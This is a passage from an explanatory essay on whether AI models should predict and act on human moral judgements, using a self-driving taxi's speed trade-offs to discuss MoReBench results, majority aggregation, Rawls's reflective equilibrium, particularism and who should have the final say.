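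In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar tested the most recent models in this group of studies on MoReBench, an existing collection of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote lists of points that a good analysis should cover. In open-ended answers to 100 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 71% of the philosophers' points, by weight, and GPT-5.4 covered 68%. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because nobody had asked the models for complete lists. When the models received the same task as the philosophers, their lists covered 89% and 88%, and also included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

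This is good evidence that the models can identify which considerations matter, but the test may be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller and older model, covered 81%. Either this ability is now very common, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or the automated judge matches points too loosely. A list of considerations also doesn't show how much weight each one gets. Two models could both list "delay to the passenger" and "danger to cyclists" and still differ a thousandfold in V.

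*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and two groups of people, totalling 867, judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's character across these choices in the same order as people did, but described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. People might therefore change their verdict more than the models would if the doctor stood to gain a large reward for reporting the fraud.

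A taxi company can use the same idea to test whether a model's stated reasons determine its choices. If the model's stated reason for allowing a higher speed is that the passenger's daughter couldn't breathe, the company can change only that fact, so that the daughter is late for school instead. The model should then refuse. If it still allows the higher speed, its stated reason did not determine its choice.

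## Whether predicted judgements should decide

Suppose a taxi company's model predicts without error what each resident would say about any case. The company could let the predictions set its taxis' speeds, but even perfect accuracy doesn't settle whether it should.

### The case for following the predictions

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) looked for a general method to replace ad hoc rules for self-driving cars, kidney exchanges and other applications. One of their two proposals is to train a program on cases that people have labelled as right or wrong, with each case described by features that philosophers and psychologists consider morally relevant.

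The features have to cover more than outcomes. In the trust game, one player has $100 and may give any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the second player may return some of it. If the first player gives $50, the second receives $150, and many people would think it wrong to keep it all. Their reason is what the first player did earlier, which a list of final sums leaves out.

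Conitzer and colleagues give two reasons why such a program could be morally better than the people it learns from, though some critics expect it to be no better. Combining many people's views may cancel out their individual mistakes, so the program could rightly reject some of its training labels. It might also find general principles that nobody had noticed, which people could use to improve their judgement.

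Engineers also have no agreed moral theory to program instead. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) illustrates the disagreement with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Utilitarians say we must divert it, some of their opponents say we must not, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of survival. Moral theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, so an engineer who ignores the public's intuitions in favour of a theory is relying on those of a few philosophers.

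Their other argument is about legitimacy. In a democracy the public should help shape policy, and public support counts in a policy's favour, though not decisively. This is a good argument for consulting residents, but a weaker one for predicting their answers. The company can predict a resident's answer correctly without her hearing the other side, having a chance to change her mind or voting for anyone.

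### When individual errors cancel

Errors cancel when they are independent and people are right more often than wrong. Suppose residents are asked whether a taxi may overtake a cyclist on a narrow road, and each has an independent 60% chance of judging correctly. The majority of a large group will then almost certainly be right. But if they all imagine the scene from the passenger's seat, and this lowers each resident's chance to 40%, asking more residents makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even if their errors remain independent.

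| Each person is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

In the second case, asking more people makes the result worse. Averaging also preserves a shared bias, although it doesn't magnify it. If residents' answers about acceptable delay are typically off by three minutes in either direction, the average of 100 independent answers is typically off by only 0.3 minutes. If a shared bias also lowers every answer by two minutes, the average of a million answers will still be two minutes too low.

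The company can't tell from agreement alone which case it is in, because a shared bias also produces agreement. Nichols (2026) mentions in *Moral Learning* that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to take from outsiders. A survey of the Mbuti would find a consensus on this without asking the outsiders.

Agreement across cultures is better evidence, since different groups are less likely to share a bias. Savulescu and colleagues accept it as support for an intuition that nobody has shown to be prejudiced. But they point out that the view that women should be subordinate was once almost universal, and that future people may see our preference for humans over animals as we now see that view.

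Combining people's judgements can cancel out good ones as well as mistakes. When nearly everyone accepted slavery, an abolitionist's answers would have looked like random errors, and a program trained on everyone's labels would have learned to disregard them.

### What a perfect prediction leaves open

Most residents may think something is acceptable even though it is wrong. To go from predicting their judgement to making a decision, the company must also assume that residents judge this kind of case well. The philosopher John Harris rejects that step entirely and calls the Moral Machine's results useless. Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position, in which an intuition gives some support to a policy unless it turns out to come from prejudice. That seems right, but it requires someone to investigate where the intuitions come from.

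It is also unclear which judgement the machine should predict. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would get a kidney. He had no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. His judgement after a night's sleep might well have been different. People also judge differently in different roles. In an earlier study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives in a crash. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car, one that protected them and their families scored 50 and one that would sacrifice them scored 19. Even perfect predictions of both answers would not show which one a machine should act on.

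Predicting people's judgements perfectly can be a defect, because people answer the same dilemma differently when the wording changes. Conitzer and colleagues note that a machine meant to predict these answers must reproduce the inconsistency, while one meant to judge coherently may need to avoid it.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* therefore proposes predicting what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. It argues that these are people's own standards, since they criticise one another for ignorance and bias. The effect of being informed can be tested by giving people the facts and asking for their judgement. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall held that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and researchers reported evidence for this in 1976. A taxi company could likewise show residents the accident figures and ask them again.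 But it can't find a perfectly impartial resident, so the further its model's predictions depart from residents' real answers, the more they depend on the developers' idea of impartiality.

Judgements also change. A model trained in 2026 will apply the judgements of 2026 until someone retrains it, and retraining may not be enough. If taxis have passed close to cyclists for ten years, residents may have come to see this as normal, and a new survey would partly measure the effect of the old survey.

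### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a machine should not aim to satisfy preferences, even if it knows them. The paper rejects four assumptions: that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that a rational machine maximises expected utility, that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

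In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and do so differently in different contexts. A stated preference is therefore only evidence about what someone cares about, and it may concern the wrong thing. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. A developer would learn from that answer what users would enjoy, but not whether they think such a model should exist, all things considered.

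Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to follow norms suited to their role, which everyone affected should help negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would help someone through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. They still allow a learned reward for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one good against another, such as time against comfort when planning a trip. A self-driving taxi could therefore learn how smoothly a passenger likes to ride, but her preferences should not determine how closely it passes a cyclist.

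However, "drive with due care" leaves V open, as the principles in a written constitution do, and one of the methods Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest is to train machines on people's judgements of good assistance. This brings back predicted judgements, but the company would now ask "What may cyclists reasonably expect of a taxi?" instead of "What would you prefer?" This is an improvement, because wanting to get home sooner doesn't answer the new question. It doesn't remove shared bias, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most of the people labelling data don't notice a form of discrimination, the resulting system will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy they discuss is to choose judges from those most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know most about it.

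### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) worked out a way to use judgements as evidence without assuming that each one is correct. He starts by selecting judges who have ordinary intelligence and knowledge, an open mind, an awareness of their own prejudices, and enough sympathy to weigh other people's interests as if they were their own. He doesn't select them by their opinions, because he later counts their agreement in favour of a principle, and choosing them that way would make the argument circular.

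He next sets conditions for selecting the judgements. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned. She must feel certain of her verdict, and other competent judges must decide similar cases in the same way at other times. She must also not have reached her verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since that verdict couldn't be used to test the principle.

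The third step is to look for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts. A principle is acceptable if it belongs to a successful explication, convinces competent judges in open discussion, settles cases they had found difficult, and sometimes overrides a judgement that conflicts with it.

| Step | Rawls | Fitting a model to a survey |
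|---|---|---|
| Choosing judges | People with the required knowledge and habits of mind | Usually whoever takes part |
| Choosing judgements | Confident, stable verdicts on real cases | Answers to invented cases, often forced |
| Finding a rule | Principles in ordinary language, as few as possible | Weights that make the answers most probable |
| Handling a mismatch | Revise the principle, or decide that the judgement was wrong | Treat the answer as noise, or use a more flexible model |
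| Testing the rule | Discussion, and success with disputed cases | Accuracy on unseen answers |

The two methods have a lot in common. Rawls expects individual quirks to cancel when many people judge many cases. He also says that an explication is not a theory of what causes people's judgements. Similarly, a weighted sum can predict kidney choices without describing how people make them.

Rawls's method and a model fitted to human judgements differ most in how they handle a conflict between a judgement and a rule. Rawls observes that people often blame someone for a character trait that the person could not have avoided even by choosing to. They often withdraw the blame when shown that it conflicts with a rule they accept. A model fitted to their first answers would learn to blame people for such traits, and would score well on unseen answers by doing so.

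However, Rawls's selection of judgements is a problem for anyone who wants an exchange rate, because it excludes most close calls, which are the most useful cases for estimating V. If the company kept only confident and stable judgements, it would learn little more than that a taxi shouldn't risk a life to save a second. Rawls would have to settle the close cases using principles drawn from the clear ones, and those principles may not include a number.

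In later work Rawls developed the procedure into *reflective equilibrium*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in light of relevant argument and theory. Suppose residents think that a taxi should try harder to avoid a child than an adult, but also accept that every life counts equally. They might decide that their judgement was sentimental, or revise the principle to take account of the years a child has left. They would then check the revised principle against other cases, such as an elderly pedestrian. A model fitted to their judgements would simply give children a higher weight.

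*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) simulated this process and found that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. Such adjustment doesn't always remove bias. In a study cited by the encyclopedia, the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Two careful people may also end up with different principles.

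*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this process with the training of language models. People's comparisons of answers correspond to judgements, written constitutions to principles, and repeated revision to the mutual adjustment. But the revision often changes only the answers and leaves the principles as they were. For example, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about how to conform to whatever principles they receive. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons on unfamiliar principles, the trained models beat models that only received the principles in their instructions. A model trained this way would also follow a bad principle more faithfully.

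### When context reverses a reason

Particularists doubt that there are general principles to find. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Levine discusses in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, holds that any consideration can count in favour of an action in one context and against it in another. Pleasure usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes it worse. Saving a taxi passenger's time is normally a reason to drive faster, but not if the passenger is on his way to attack someone.

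A weighted sum gives each minute saved the same weight in every case, so it gets the attacker's trip wrong. An extra term can fix this:

U = m − 3 × m × a

where m is the number of minutes saved and a is 1 if the passenger is on his way to attack someone and 0 otherwise. Each minute then counts +1 on an ordinary trip and −2 on the attacker's. A neural network can learn many such reversals without anyone listing them, provided that its training cases include them.

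Philosophers have a similar dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing in self-defence. A defender of principles can reply that the true principle is "killing is wrong except in self-defence", which adds a term. Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) describes the particularist's answer that no finite statement can specify when a feature becomes a reason or how reasons combine. A trained network is a very long finite statement, so if particularists are right, every network, however flexible, will misjudge some context.

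Flexible models can still be useful, since a taxi company needs a low error rate on real trips, not a correct verdict in every conceivable situation. But a high score on past trips is weak evidence about how a model will do in a context that has never come up, and if people can't read the model, they can't spot the missing exception beforehand. A successful network also wouldn't show that particularists are right. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* trains simple networks to classify moral cases and uses them to question Dancy's suggestion that such networks show how people could judge without principles.

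Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a middle view, in which some features can count for an action in one context and against it in another, while others always count the same way. An engineer could build on this by letting a flexible model learn how much a minute matters in each context, while requiring that added danger to a cyclist always count against an action.

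### Who has the last word

The most cautious arrangement is to use predictions as advice. The surgeon at 3 a.m. could see what he would probably have decided when rested, or what the local public would say, and then choose for himself. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* points out that models that learn without human categories can predict that people will call an act wrong but can't explain why. Advice without reasons is hard to evaluate, and a tired surgeon with only a few minutes will probably just follow it. Someone also has to realise that a case calls for advice. Churchill (2026), in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, argues that a machine could be excellent at ethical reasoning and still fail to recognise an ethical issue.

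A second arrangement gives predictions a limited role beside fixed rules. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) has experts choose which features of a dilemma may count, and uses citizens' judgements to break ties when the experts can't agree. A program then turns the majority's answers into readable rules. The researchers tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, with about 15,500 responses from 1,200 people. In all 16, the majority chose to spare the people crossing legally.

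The program's rule fitted every answer, but it included unnecessary conditions on how many women, men and young people each action would spare. A condition on legality alone fits all 16 majority choices. The German code would forbid the conditions on sex and age, and a lawyer could read the rule and strike them out, but the same flaw in a neural network might go unnoticed.

Fixed limits also leave less for public judgement to decide. Suppose the law allows taxis to cause at most one cyclist's death per ten million trips. A setting that saves two minutes per trip but causes three deaths over that many trips is then illegal, even if it is popular. Residents' predicted judgements could still decide between two legal settings, one that saves no time and causes 0.5 deaths and another that saves a minute per trip and causes 0.9. Choosing the faster one means accepting an extra death for every 417,000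 hours saved. Setting the legal limit also involves a trade-off, but voters can remove the legislators who set it.

Savulescu and colleagues would give public opinion much more weight where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus, so no majority could make a taxi favour one ethnic group. Their method feeds people's attitudes into a deliberation that looks for coherence between attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare this with referendums, which let the public decide directly but often give coarse results that miss people's reasons. The method's main weakness is that somebody has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. It will get a substantial trial in Singapore. Bauer (2026) reports that Savulescu co-leads a national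 research programme there that is named after the method and covers artificial intelligence among other subjects.

The last arrangement is to act on the prediction automatically, as in the automatic voter for cars with failed brakes. Engineers write a car's rules long before an emergency, so there is time to debate any case they can foresee. The lack of time to consult anyone during the emergency is therefore an argument for automatic decisions only in cases that nobody foresaw, where a model trained on past judgements is also least reliable. In such cases, a company could have its taxis slow down whenever that is safe, and give the recordings to people who can decide the rule for next time.
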